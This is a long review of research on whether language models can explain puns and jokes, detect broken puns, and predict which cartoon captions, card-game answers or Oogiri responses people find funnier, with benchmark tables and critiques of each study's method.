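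In one joke, three elves sit at laptops, and one of them, looking distressed, says, "It's from Santa, and it goes way, way beyond jolly." No model covered the hard element of this joke, which is that Santa is a boss making an improper advance to an employee. In another, two sharks discuss "groceries", and only 40 per cent of models explained that they mean the swimmer one of them is carrying. In a third, a man sits contentedly on a giant egg while a woman wonders how to tell him that it isn't his. Only 27 per cent of models explained that this should be obvious because people don't lay eggs, but this score is harder to interpret because a person who understood the joke perfectly might not bother to say that. Narad and colleagues think people find several of these jokes easy, but they give no human score for comparison.

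### Does reasoning help?

Developers train some models to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, mostly on problems in mathematics, science and programming. This training also seems to help them explain jokes. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share an architecture, but R1, which has the extra training, scored 79.8 per cent on HumorBench, and V3 scored 72.2 per cent. R1-Zero, whose reasoning training used only scientific and technical problems, did nearly as well as R1. Microsoft's Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, which was trained to reason about mathematics and code, also beat the model it was built from.

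The comparison is slightly unfair because the outputs of R1-Zero and Phi-4 Reasoning Plus include their reasoning. Narad and colleagues let the judge see the last 1,000 tokens of this reasoning, with instructions not to penalise extra material, so a model that tried several interpretations had more chances to mention the required one. R1's advantage over V3 is better evidence, though R1's training covered more than science and mathematics.

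Longer reasoning has had mixed effects. On HumorBench, OpenAI's reasoning models and Qwen Plus generally improved when allowed to reason for longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 80.4 to 83.6 per cent with a small reasoning allowance, then fell as the allowance grew. The model rarely used its full allowance, so the limit did not cause the decline, which Narad and colleagues leave unexplained. When Liang and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, the one that reasons before answering was 17 points better at detecting dark humour, but 4 points worse at matching New Yorker captions and 12 points worse at filling in the missing part of a meme.

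The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. Vural and colleagues trained open models on worked examples that follow the incongruity theory: find what is odd in the drawing, find the reading that makes sense of it, then test each caption against that reading. They also trained the models with rewards for correct choices and attention to the drawing. Together, these methods raised a small Qwen model's accuracy at matching captions to drawings from 43 to 60 per cent, and a large one's from 56 to 69. Telling the small model to think step by step raised its accuracy only to 46 per cent.

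### Which kinds of joke fail

A model can do well on average and still rarely understand one kind of joke. Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025), in *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, collected 600 jokes, 150 of each of four types. The first two types are puns on a single word with two meanings, like the ball pun, and puns on words that sound alike, like the boat that was "for sail". The other two are popular jokes from Reddit that need only common knowledge, and popular Reddit jokes that are topical. A topical joke might say that new Teslas come with "an Elon Musk" instead of a new-car smell.

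Eight models each explained every joke, producing 4,800 explanations. The models were larger and smaller versions of Llama 3.1, Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o, and two Llama models retrained to reason like DeepSeek-R1. One of the researchers gave each explanation two scores from 0 to 5, one for accuracy (freedom from mistakes) and one for completeness. An explanation counted as good if it scored at least 4 on both. Two students re-marked a sample of 320 and agreed with the researcher on about 80 per cent of the pass-or-fail verdicts.

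GPT-4o did best, but no model explained all four types reliably. The models generally left things out more often than they got things wrong. In Loakman and colleagues' regression, the odds of a good explanation were about 1.8 times as high for double-meaning puns as for sound-alike puns. Compared with the same sound-alike puns, the odds were 0.60 times as high for ordinary Reddit jokes and 0.56 times as high for topical ones. The large drop was therefore between puns and Reddit jokes, and topicality added little to it on average.

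Topicality did matter more for small models. In one joke, Tide, a detergent brand, could afford a Super Bowl advertisement thanks to a new market in teenage snacks. The full-size versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama all connected the joke with the 2018 craze in which teenagers dared one another to eat laundry pods. GPT-4o Mini instead explained the joke by saying that teenagers are messy eaters.

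Sound-alike puns cause a different problem because models learn from spelling, which is an unreliable guide to sound. *PunGraph* (2026) tested this by asking Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, to supply the second word of such puns, like "sale" for "sail". Most of its mistakes were words that didn't sound enough like the first.

Loakman and colleagues admit that the models had probably seen most of these jokes in training. But explanations of the jokes are much rarer online, since people seldom ask why a joke is funny when thousands of others have voted for it. A model that explains one correctly is therefore unlikely to be repeating an explanation it saw in training.

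### A pun and its ruined versions

The examples so far were all real jokes, so a model could safely assume there was something to explain. Zangari and Marcuzzo took away that certainty in two steps, testing seven models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1.

The first step tested models on the six formulas, such as "Old bankers never die", that nearly always indicate a pun in the standard collection. For each formula, the researchers gathered 100 puns and 100 pun-free sentences that used it. The resulting dataset, PunnyPattern, has 1,200 sentences, including "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke" and a version in which the comedian's life became chaotic. Judging by the published scores, GPT-4o misclassified about 22 per cent of the pun-free sentences as puns, and DeepSeek-R1 about 43 per cent.

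For the second step, PunBreak, the researchers took 200 puns and replaced the punning word in each. One example is the pun "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", which works because "dragon" sounds like "drag on".

| New ending | How it relates to the original | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| wyvern | A near-synonym of "dragon" | The sound of "drag on" |
| prolong | A near-synonym of "drag on" | The dragon |
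| brag gone | Sounds like "dragon" | Both meanings |
| tick | A random word | The sound and both meanings |

Each type of replacement produced 200 sentences, none of them a valid pun. GPT-4o, the best model overall, rejected only 33 per cent of the sound-alike versions, the "brag gone" kind. It did best on the "prolong" kind but rejected only 59 per cent, when random guessing would reject half. The models correctly rejected more than 80 per cent of random sentences, so they don't label every sentence a pun. They mistake the altered sentences for puns because those sentences resemble real ones.

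The models also had to name the two words in the supposed pun and give the meaning of each. Five native English speakers examined 80 wrong answers from each of three models. An answer could contain more than one kind of mistake.

| Mistake in the explanation | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence does not support one of the meanings | 66 | 49 | 50 |
| The two words do not sound or look enough alike | 50 | 39 | 27 |
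| A word does not have the meaning given | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| The two meanings are too similar | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The models mostly got the meanings of words right, but they made mistakes about whether the sentence called for a second meaning and whether one word could be heard as another.

Having to name the words still helped GPT-4o on new examples. Zangari and Marcuzzo's comparison prompt already contained a definition of a pun and six examples. When they also asked for the pair of words, GPT-4o's F1 score, which penalises both missed puns and false alarms, rose from 81 to 87 on newly collected puns and near-puns. On the older standard collection, its score fell from 93 to 87. This drop would be expected if the request makes a model rely less on formulas, because formulas usually give the right answer in the older collection.

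### Matching a pattern or repairing a joke

One interpretation of these failures is that models recognise the form of a pun and then make up an explanation that fits it. The other, which Zangari and Marcuzzo also consider, is that models repair the joke. A person who reads that long fairy tales tend to "brag gone" may well assume the writer meant "dragon" and get the joke. If models do the same, they have understood the pun, and their only failure is not keeping to the text as written.

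The two sets of sentences help somewhat in choosing between these explanations. A familiar formula alone misled GPT-4o about 22 per cent of the time. A damaged copy of a particular pun misled it between 41 and 67 per cent of the time, most often when the replacement sounded like the original, which made the original easiest to recover. The model must therefore be doing more than matching formulas, and repairing the joke would fit these results. But repair is a poor explanation for "tick", which leaves only the first half of the sentence to rebuild the joke from. A model that accepts it must be remembering the original or going by the sentence's shape.

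The error analysis can't settle the matter. If a model explained the "wyvern" sentence by pairing "wyvern" with "drag on", a marker would rightly object that the words sound nothing alike, though the model might have been recalling the original pun. It would help to count how often the explanations mention the word the researchers removed, and to add a human baseline, because Zangari and Marcuzzo do not report how many people would accept "brag gone" as a pun.

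Models may also tend to agree that whatever they are shown is a pun. *I See What You Did There* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models for this tendency, using 445 puns that combine a picture with a caption, such as two pears holding hands over the words "We make a great pear". Two altered versions of each pun removed the wordplay, for example by replacing the pears with another object. The researchers asked whether each item was a pun and, separately, whether it was not a pun. The reversed question raised GPT-5.1's rejection of false sound-alike puns from 38 to 58 per cent. The tendency to agree therefore accounts for some of the errors, but GPT-5.1 still accepted about four in ten of them.

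Asking for an explanation had a larger effect. The percentages below are for sound-alike puns.

| Model | Real puns accepted, yes-or-no question | Real puns accepted, with explanation | False puns rejected, yes-or-no question | False puns rejected, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 93 | 79 | 38 | 91 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 84 | 33 | 79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98 | 97 | 27 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97 | 97 | 13 | 35 |

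GPT-5.1 also rejected more real puns, but the average of its success rates on puns and non-puns rose from 66 to 85 per cent, so it had become better at telling them apart and wasn't just rejecting more of both. If models could recognise only the form of a pun, asking for an explanation should have produced more invented explanations. GPT-5.1 instead seems to have usually been able to tell whether a pun worked, but didn't check unless the task required it. Part of the gain may come from the prompt itself, since asking for two words and two meanings reveals what a pun needs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still accepted about two-thirds of the false puns and supplied explanations for them.

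### Old jokes and older models

Memory can distort these results in both directions. A model that has seen a pun many times will recognise it easily, which inflates its score on real puns. The same memory makes the ruined version harder to reject, because the model so easily recalls the original. Zangari and Marcuzzo think that most of the models had seen many of their puns before, and they do not claim to have separated memory from the other causes. To reduce the problem, they collected 128 puns that they found on websites, remembered or invented. A small language model they trained on the standard collection scored 92.5 on that collection but 64 on the new puns and their pun-free rewrites, so much of what it had learned applied only to the old set.

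Xu and colleagues' puns are less likely to be familiar, because GPT-4o wrote the captions for the study from pairs of dictionary words. People then filtered out the weak examples. GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, so it was judging puns it had written. When it had to explain its judgements, it failed to recognise 16 per cent of its own sound-alike puns as puns.

The models in PunBreak and in Loakman and colleagues' experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, and the leaderboard on the project page *HumorBench* (Narad, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) dates from July 2025. HumorBench's elements are probably almost too easy to test current models, given how far o3 was ahead of GPT-4o. The tendency to accept broken puns has lasted longer. On a plain yes-or-no question, GPT-5.1, from late 2025, rejected only a few more false picture puns than GPT-4o. No experiment described here has tested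 the leading models of late 2026 on the broken puns.

### What a good explanation is worth

A correct explanation of an unfamiliar joke is good evidence that a model has found both meanings and the connection between them, since neither is spelled out. The evidence is much weaker if the model would be equally confident explaining an altered version that no longer works as a joke. A grader who sees only explanations of real jokes cannot tell whether the model checks that a joke works or assumes that it does. While explaining picture puns, Gemini 3 Pro recognised 97 per cent of the real ones but also accepted almost a third of the false ones.

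Even a model that passes both tests may rank jokes badly. One of Hessel and colleagues' cartoons shows people with enormous coffee mugs. The winning caption was "Can you please pass the cow?", and a losing one was "Welcome to Insomniacs Anonymous". Both fit the drawing and can be explained in a sentence or two. The first works because that much coffee needs a lot of milk, and the second because it keeps people awake. Neither explanation gives a reason why readers should prefer the first caption.

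## Can models tell which joke people will find funnier?

In Hessel and colleagues' ranking test, a model sees two captions for the same *New Yorker* cartoon and has to pick the one people found funnier, so guessing scores 50 per cent. *Anamnesis* (2026) reprints a pair in which both captions sound like an estate agent: "It comes with sub-par schools but a world-class trauma center" and "If we time it right, I can get you in this house today." People found the second funnier, and choosing it means predicting their taste.

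### How the losing caption sets the difficulty

In *Humor in AI*, Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024) published more than 250 million ratings of 2.2 million captions from 365 of the weekly contests. Readers rate each caption online as unfunny (1), somewhat funny (2) or funny (3). The average caption scores 1.21, and even the ten best in a contest average only 1.82. The voting software shows popular captions more often, so captions in the top 5 per cent get about 820 ratings each and those in the bottom half about 85.

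A contest attracts about 6,000 captions. Because all of them are ranked, researchers can make the test easier or harder by changing which captions they pair. The usual easy pair has one caption from ranks 1 to 10 and one from ranks 1000 to 1009. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) added a hard pair, with one caption from ranks 30 to 39 and one from ranks 300 to 309. A caption in 1,000th place still ranks above about five-sixths of the entries, and one in 300th place is in the top 5 per cent.

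BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, also includes a harder version of caption ranking. LLM Stats' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* lists Google's Gemma 4 31B first, with an average of 74.4 per cent across the collection. A model could reach that average by doing well on logic and arithmetic while still guessing at captions.

Ordinary people and the models of 2024 did about equally badly on the easy pairs. When Zhang and colleagues tested both on 200 pairs, crowd workers picked the higher-ranked caption about 61 per cent of the time and GPT-4 Turbo up to 67 per cent. Each figure has a standard error of more than 3 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

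The researchers then showed judges the top ten captions beside ten from around 1,000th place and asked which group was funnier overall. GPT-4 Turbo's best score rose to 77.5 per cent, while crowd workers stayed below 60. Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor and one of the paper's authors, scored 94 per cent.

Comparing groups should be easier than comparing pairs because mistakes about single captions partly cancel out. If a judge's errors are independent and normally distributed, 67 per cent accuracy on pairs corresponds to a difference of 0.44 standard deviations between the good caption and the weaker one. Averaging ten captions on each side multiplies this difference by √10, to 1.39, which corresponds to 92 per cent accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo gained much less than that, so its errors about the captions for one cartoon are probably related, as they would be if it had misread the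 scene. The same arithmetic converts Mankoff's 94 per cent on groups to only about 69 per cent on pairs, so comparing that 94 per cent with the models' scores on pairs would be misleading.

### Training a model on the voters' choices

A model might choose the wrong caption because it misreads the drawing, misses the joke or doesn't share the voters' taste. Zhou and colleagues worked on each cause, using 279 cartoons for training and 100 for testing.

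GPT-4o's descriptions of 89 of the 379 cartoons contained mistakes. One cartoon shows a man selling hot dogs to a woman at the foot of a pyramid, but GPT-4o described two tourists looking at a map. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* includes what appears to be the same cartoon, with one caption saying the grill marks could pass for hieroglyphs. A model judging that caption from GPT-4o's description is unlikely to understand the joke. Correcting the descriptions raised GPT-4o's accuracy on easy pairs from 70 to 73 per cent.

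The researchers used o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, to explain the jokes, and gave its explanations to GPT-4o. A humour expert judged that more than 85 per cent of them captured what was funny. With these explanations, GPT-4o scored 76 per cent, while explanations it had written itself lowered its score to 71 per cent. Although o1-preview explained captions well, the full version of o1 picked the better caption in only 69 per cent of easy pairs.

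To match people's taste, Zhou and colleagues first told models to judge as a particular kind of person. GPT-4o did best as a female lawyer, one of nine personas, scoring 76.5 per cent against 73.5 per cent with no persona. The comparison used 200 pairs, so the gain could be luck. GPT-4o also scored 73.5 per cent when told it was Bob Mankoff.

They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on 5,580 pairs of captions, half easy and half hard, each labelled with the voters' preference. On the 100 test cartoons, accuracy rose from 67.3 to 82.4 per cent for easy pairs and from 53.9 to 63.2 per cent for hard ones. (GPT-4o had scored higher on the smaller sample used for the personas.) The training data also included explanations, but a version trained without them still reached 79.4 and 59.7 per cent, so most of the gain came from the labels.

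Five experts on the contest, including Mankoff, judged pairs from 50 of the test cartoons. They averaged 78 per cent on easy pairs and 61.6 on hard ones. Mankoff did best, with 85.3 and 68. The trained model scored slightly above the experts' average and slightly below Mankoff, though the margins are small for a test of this size.

The experts and the model took slightly different tests. The experts' easy pairs matched the top caption with the one ranked 1,000th, while the model's better caption could be any of the top ten, so the experts probably had the easier pairs. The experts also saw the drawings, while the model was given corrected descriptions. More importantly, the experts chose the caption they found funnier, so they could lose points for disagreeing with the voters even when they hadn't misjudged the joke. The model, however, had learned from thousands of examples which captions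 this audience prefers.

Training on people's choices has helped with other jokes too. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) describes an entry in a competition for writing jokes to order. In its tests on several collections of jokes, predictors trained on people's choices between two jokes agreed with people more often than a language model that was only asked which joke was better.

### A model trained to reason like a caption writer

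*Смешной мем или кринж — ИИ знает лучше вас* ("Funny meme or cringe: AI knows better than you"; Antipov, 2026) reports that a model with 72 billion parameters judged captions correctly 76.1 per cent of the time, compared with 65.6 per cent for people without special experience and 55.6 per cent for the same model before its humour training. The model is the largest in the study by Vural and colleagues, which Mankoff co-authored. The previous section covers the study's results on matching captions to cartoons.

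The researchers started from Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-VL. They first trained it on writing about captions, such as guides and editors' analyses. It then learned from worked examples that DeepSeek-R1 had written and GPT-4o had rephrased to sound more like a caption writer. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote several answers to each question, and training made the better-scoring answers more likely. The score was:

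> R = λₐ × accuracy + λ_f × format + (only if the choice is correct) (λₚ × perception + λₛ × style)

Each λ is a weight. For ranking, the accuracy term rewards choosing the caption that the crowd preferred, and the format term rewards a correctly formatted answer. For the other two terms, a small Qwen model judges whether the reasoning picks up the important details of the drawing and whether it follows caption writers' advice on style. The model being trained can earn those two rewards only if it chooses the right caption.

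Vural and colleagues also tested the model on the same kinds of easy and hard pairs that Zhou and colleagues had used. The table shows both teams' results as percentages of correct choices.

| Judge | Source | Hessel and colleagues' pairs | Easy pairs (ranks 1–10 and 1000–1009) | Hard pairs (ranks 30–39 and 300–309) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 ordinary people | Vural and colleagues | 66 | 55 | 52 |
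| One expert caption writer | Vural and colleagues | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Qwen 72B before training | Vural and colleagues | 56 | 54 | 50 |
| Qwen 72B after training | Vural and colleagues | 76 | 63 | 51 |
| o3 | Vural and colleagues | 63 | 69 | 55 |
| GPT-4o before training | Zhou and colleagues | – | 67 | 54 |
| GPT-4o after training | Zhou and colleagues | – | 82 | 63 |
| Average of five experts | Zhou and colleagues | – | 78 | 62 |

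The trained Qwen model beat all the other models only on Hessel and colleagues' pairs, which is the result Antipov reports. OpenAI's o3 beat it on the easy pairs without special training, and the Qwen model did no better than chance on the hard pairs.

The expert's scores fall even more steeply, from 100 per cent to 60 and then 40. Vural and colleagues attribute this to a difference in taste between editors and voters. That is plausible, since the magazine's editors choose the finalists from which Hessel and colleagues built their pairs. But the expert may also have remembered some of the finalists, which are the captions a follower of the contest is most likely to remember, and a perfect score is hard to get on taste alone. The scores are also round numbers, so the expert may have judged only a few of the other pairs.

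Tests on smaller versions of the model show which parts of the training helped. The untrained 7-billion-parameter version stayed at about 55 per cent accuracy on Hessel and colleagues' pairs when asked to think step by step. Training it on the writing about captions and the worked examples raised accuracy to 57 per cent, reinforcement learning alone raised it to 59, and all three stages together raised it to 64. The test has only a few hundred pairs, so differences of two or three points mean little, but the full method does seem to work better than the partial versions.

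On the easy and hard pairs that both models were tested on, GPT-4o gained more from plain examples of voters' choices (15 points on easy pairs and 9 on hard ones) than Qwen did from being taught how captions work (9 points and 1). GPT-4o was probably the stronger model to begin with, and it trained on exactly the kinds of pair in its test, so the comparison does not prove that the examples work better.

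### Choosing the funniest of ten cards

Fettach and colleagues tested more recent models on cruder humour. In *Cards Against Humanity*, a black card has a sentence with a blank, which players fill from their white cards, many of them obscene. In the online version that supplied the data, one player picks the funniest of ten white cards. The researchers gave each of five models 4,947 rounds that people had played, showing every round twice with the cards in a different order each time.

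The models chose the player's card in 13 to 18 per cent of rounds, when guessing would give 10. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, followed by Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, with DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 behind. All five did worse than a rule that ignores the black card and always picks the white card that players had chosen most often in other rounds, which matched the player 19.11 per cent of the time. A conventional machine-learning program trained on players' choices reached 19.77 per cent. Unlike the language models, both the rule and the program had data on what players like.

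Two models agreed in 21 to 45 per cent of rounds, depending on the pair, far more often than either agreed with the player. When shown the same cards in a new order, models repeated their choice between 49.5 per cent (GPT-5.2) and 63.3 per cent (Grok 4) of the time.

Some of this behaviour has little to do with the joke. DeepSeek-V3.2 favoured the third card in the list, Grok 4 the last, and Claude Opus 4.5 the early ones. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had weaker preferences of this kind. The models also favoured certain subjects:

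| Subject of the chosen card | People | GPT-5.2 | The other four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The body and its functions | 21% | 24% | 31–40% |
| Sex | 24% | 15% | 29–38% |
| Politics and society | 14% | 6–8% | 6–8% |
| Identity, such as race or gender | 10% | 3–5% | 3–5% |

A simple statistical model given only the cards' positions and subjects, without the black card, could predict 36 per cent of Grok 4's choices but only 17 per cent of GPT-5.2's. Fettach and colleagues suggest that both biases help to explain why the models agree with one another. Subject may well help, but position can't explain much of the agreement, because the researchers compared one model's choice in the first ordering with the other model's choice in the second. Two models that both tended to choose the third card would usually have picked different cards.

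Fettach and colleagues suspect that safety training steers models away from jokes that offend. This would fit the shortage of political and identity cards, but not the surplus of bodily and sexual ones. Whatever the cause, combining the judgments of several models can't correct the errors they share.

A model that matches players poorly on average could still match one group well. The researchers looked for this among 824 players, some of whom gave details such as gender, politics or country, and found no sign of large differences between groups. There were too few players to rule out small differences.

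### How well could any judge do?

A score of 18 per cent may not be as poor as it sounds, because each round records only one player's pick, and other players might have chosen differently. Fettach and colleagues could not measure how often players agree, because no two players in their data judged the same cards. The highest score a model could reach is therefore unknown, but it must be at least about 20 per cent, because the program trained on players' choices scored that much.

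Suppose that in every round a quarter of players would pick the same favourite card and the rest would spread evenly over the other nine. A judge that always found the favourite would match the recorded player 25 per cent of the time. A second player would match the first much less often:

> 0.25² + 9 × (0.75 / 9)² = 0.125

In this example two players agree in 12.5 per cent of rounds, so a model that matched 18 per cent would agree with a player more often than another player would. The high agreement between models therefore does not prove that their sense of humour is alien, because people may disagree with one another just as much as the models disagree with people. The popularity rule is better evidence that the models fall short, because it shows that a judge can do better on the same noisy picks.

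Other measurements suggest that people agree very little about what is funny. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects figures for agreement between raters, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.16 for crowd ratings of how funny 27,282 tweets were and 0.52 for ratings of how offensive a different set of jokes was.

The caption contest gives judges a much more reliable target. If individual ratings on the three-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.7, the average of 820 ratings has a standard error of about 0.02. The top ten captions beat the average caption by 0.6, so chance should rarely affect which caption in an easy pair ranks higher. It matters more in hard pairs, where the averages are closer.

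Even a steady average is difficult for one person to predict. In Vural and colleagues' study, 21 ordinary people were right on only 55 per cent of the easy pairs, and crowd workers in Zhang and colleagues' study scored about 61 per cent. Mankoff comments in the latter paper that "humans cannot infallibly predict what other humans will find funny." Even without training on voters' choices, then, GPT-4o ranks captions no worse than ordinary people do. Models did rank them worse than experts, but training GPT-4o on those choices closed most of that gap.

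### Was the ability missing or only untuned?

*HumorRank* (2026), which compared jokes by nine models, found that no LLM judge evaluated humour reliably by default. But a model's default behaviour can understate its ability. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on examples from only 279 cartoons raised its accuracy by 15 points on easy pairs for 100 cartoons it had not trained on. Such a small set seems unlikely to have taught it wordplay, irony and the jokes' cultural background from nothing. More probably, GPT-4o could already pick up most of what makes a caption work, and the examples taught it how much weight these voters give to each quality.

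On this view, GPT-4o mostly lacked information about the audience, which a person new to the magazine would also need. The personas' failure doesn't count against this, because telling a model to judge like a lawyer doesn't tell it which captions the voters like. A written description of the voters' taste might have worked better.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much of such taste can be put into words. They had language models examine texts that people had liked or disliked and propose criteria to separate them. They then compared predictions based on these criteria with those of a model trained directly on the texts and the human verdicts. For humour, creative writing and peer review, the criteria accounted for 61 to 85 per cent of the preference that the researchers could predict. The humour data included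 jokes with votes from Reddit but no cartoons. If captions are similar, a model could judge them largely from a good list of criteria, but it would have to learn the rest from examples.

The results on hard pairs are more consistent with the models lacking an ability. Training raised GPT-4o only to 63 per cent, and the Qwen model stayed at 51. But the experts averaged just 62 per cent, so the pairs themselves may limit accuracy. Both captions are good and differ little, and voters' reasons for preferring one may be close to random.

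Another possibility is that fine-tuning taught GPT-4o a shortcut. Voters might prefer short captions, for instance, or captions on certain subjects, and a model could learn this without getting any better at understanding the jokes. Such a shortcut can work well. In the card game, the popularity rule beat five leading models without using the set-up. Researchers could test for a shortcut by training a second model on the captions without descriptions of the drawings. If it also reached about 80 per cent on easy pairs, GPT-4o's improvement would be weak evidence of comprehension, because most of these captions make no sense as jokes without the cartoon.

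## Do models that write jokes judge them as people do?

People wrote the captions and cards in the ranking tests, so those tests don't show how a model judges its own jokes or another model's. A few studies have had the same models both write and judge jokes, and have asked people to rate the jokes too.

### Early studies found the writing weaker

In 2023, Sophie Jentzsch and Kristian Kersting collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT. More than 90 per cent of them repeated the same 25 jokes, according to *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*. Old jokes that a chatbot recites are a poor test of whether models understand jokes they have made up. There was still some repetition in late 2025, when journalists asked five chatbots for the funniest joke they knew for the Axios article *AI asks*. Claude and Meta AI both told the one about a librarian, Pavlov's dogs and Schrödinger's cat.

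In *A good pun is its own reword*, Xu and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4-Turbo recognised at least 96 per cent of real puns, but on a bare prompt it also mistook more than a third of other jokes and proverbs for puns. Its explanations were close to human ones. Three annotators checked whether each explanation gave the punning word, the word it suggests and both meanings. For sound-alike puns, GPT-4-Turbo named the suggested word 90 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for people and 11 per cent for Llama 2 7B.

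When the models wrote puns, they often used the two meanings separately instead of making one word carry both. Xu and colleagues call this "lazy pun generation". For example, given "peace" and "piece", a model might write "She found peace after the last piece of cake", which includes both words but isn't a pun.

*Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar imbalance that Horvitz and colleagues found in 2024. A language model could turn a satirical headline into a serious one, but had much more trouble making a serious headline funny. The ability to remove humor is weak evidence of comprehension, because far more changes will ruin a joke than create one.

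### A comedy game with eight kinds of answer

Sakabe and colleagues ran a fuller test of both abilities using Oogiri, a Japanese comedy game. Players get a topic, either a phrase or a picture, and answer with a funny line. One topic was a taxi driver who has "awakened", and in one answer the driver offers to make the traffic jam disappear.

The researchers chose 200 topics, half of them pictures, from two websites where users vote on one another's answers. For each topic they collected eight answers. Three were human answers, one with the most votes, one with an average number and one with the fewest. The fourth was a top-voted answer to an unrelated topic, and the fifth was a deliberately serious answer by GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one of the other three, trying to be funny.

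Four native Japanese speakers rated each answer from 0 to 4 for novelty, clarity, relevance, intelligence, empathy (how relatable it was) and overall funniness. No rater saw two answers to the same topic. The three models then rated all the answers on the same scales. The table gives the average scores for funniness.

| Answer | People | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
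| Human, most votes | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
| Human, average votes | 1.91 | 2.60 | 3.30 | 2.61 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| From an unrelated topic | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |
| GPT-4.1, serious | 0.98 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| GPT-4.1, funny | 1.62 | 2.90 | 3.20 | 2.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.95 | 3.35 | 2.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 | 2.79 | 3.16 | 2.83 |

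People placed all three models' answers between the low and middle human answers. This is respectable, because each model made one attempt, while the top human answer had beaten at least nine others on one website and at least 99 on the other.

Of the five specific qualities, the models fell furthest behind the top human answers on empathy. One topic asked players to tear up a coupon and say a line. The top human answer was "A funeral director shouldn't say things like, 'See you next time!'", which people rated 3.00 for empathy and 2.00 for funniness. GPT-4.1's answer, a question about whether the coupon now had zero calories, scored 1.25 for empathy and 0.75 for funniness.

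### The models' ratings barely followed people's

Across all the answers, the rank correlation between a model's funniness ratings and people's was 0.27 for Claude, 0.22 for GPT-4.1 and 0.17 for Gemini. These correlations are low, and much of each comes from differences between the kinds of answer. Within the top human answers, and within the middle ones, no model's ratings correlated with people's at more than 0.06.

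The models' ratings correlated most strongly with people's on the serious answers, at between 0.43 and 0.48. Sakabe and colleagues take this as a sign that models agree with people about what isn't funny. But some of the correlation probably arises simply because both people and models rated serious answers to written topics funnier than those to pictures.

Sakabe and colleagues do not report how well the human raters agreed with one another, so we don't know how closely a model could be expected to match them. But disagreement among the raters can't explain the whole result. People's average ratings of the top and bottom human answers differed by 1.33 points, while the gap was 0.25 for Claude, 0.18 for GPT-4.1 and 0.13 for Gemini.

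The study also reports how accurately each model predicted the order of the top, middle and bottom human answers. GPT-4.1 scored 50.9 per cent, Gemini 51.9 and Claude 54.1. Neither the main text nor the appendices give a chance level. If a model had to get the whole order right, guessing would score 17 per cent, since three answers have six possible orders, and the models did far better than chance. If the figures are the share of pairs ordered correctly, guessing would score 50 per cent and the models hardly beat it.

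The published averages strongly suggest that the figures count pairs. If ratings are independent and roughly normal, the chance that a model rates the better of two answers higher depends on the difference between their averages, divided by the combined spread. For Claude's ratings of top and bottom answers, this is:

> (2.78 − 2.53) / √(0.68² + 0.85²) = 0.23

This corresponds to 59 per cent accuracy. Averaged over the three kinds of pair, the calculation gives 53 to 56 per cent for the three models, close to the reported figures. With averages so close together, a model could not get the whole order right half the time. The same calculation gives about 82 per cent for the average of the four human raters.

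The rating scale may be partly to blame. *HumorRank* describes several failed attempts to have a language model score jokes one at a time. In one, the model rated about 12,000 jokes on four qualities, and 88.5 per cent of the combined scores were exactly 70 out of 100. In another, which used a scale from 1 to 20, 83 per cent of the scores fell between 13 and 16. A model that bunches its scores like this might do better choosing between two jokes.

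### Answers to the wrong question

Bunching does not explain how the models rated answers taken from unrelated topics. People rated these answers 0.68 for funniness, the lowest score in the study, while the models rated them between 2.2 and 3.3. On written topics, Gemini rated the unrelated answers as highly as the best human answers to the actual topic.

The unrelated answers had won votes elsewhere, so some may be amusing on their own. But the models also overrated their relevance, scoring it between 2.5 and 3.2 out of 4, while people scored it 0.9. The models seem to have found connections that people did not see, much as they did with the ruined puns. This mistake is easy to make in Oogiri, because good answers are often indirect and a determined reader can link almost any line to almost any topic.

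Sakabe and colleagues suggest that training models to be agreeable makes them less likely to give low scores. This can be only part of the reason, since all three models gave the serious answers low scores, about 1.3 or 1.4. Claude also detected the mismatch between answer and topic some of the time, giving unrelated answers 1.99 and the top human answers 2.95 on written topics. On pictures, the difference shrank to 0.23, possibly because Claude understood the pictures less well.

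The researchers also found that funniness was most closely linked to empathy in people's ratings and to novelty in those of all three models. They conclude that models have a different sense of humour from people. The choice of answers may have exaggerated this contrast. People rated the unrelated answers low on both empathy and funniness, and the models rated the serious answers low on both novelty and funniness, which strengthens each link. Repeating the comparison on ordinary answers alone would show how much of the contrast remains.

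### The best writer was the weakest judge

Gemini wrote the funniest answers of the three models and Claude the least funny, but Claude's ratings had the highest rank correlation with people's and Gemini's had the lowest. If this held generally, a model's skill at writing jokes would be a poor indicator of its skill at judging them.

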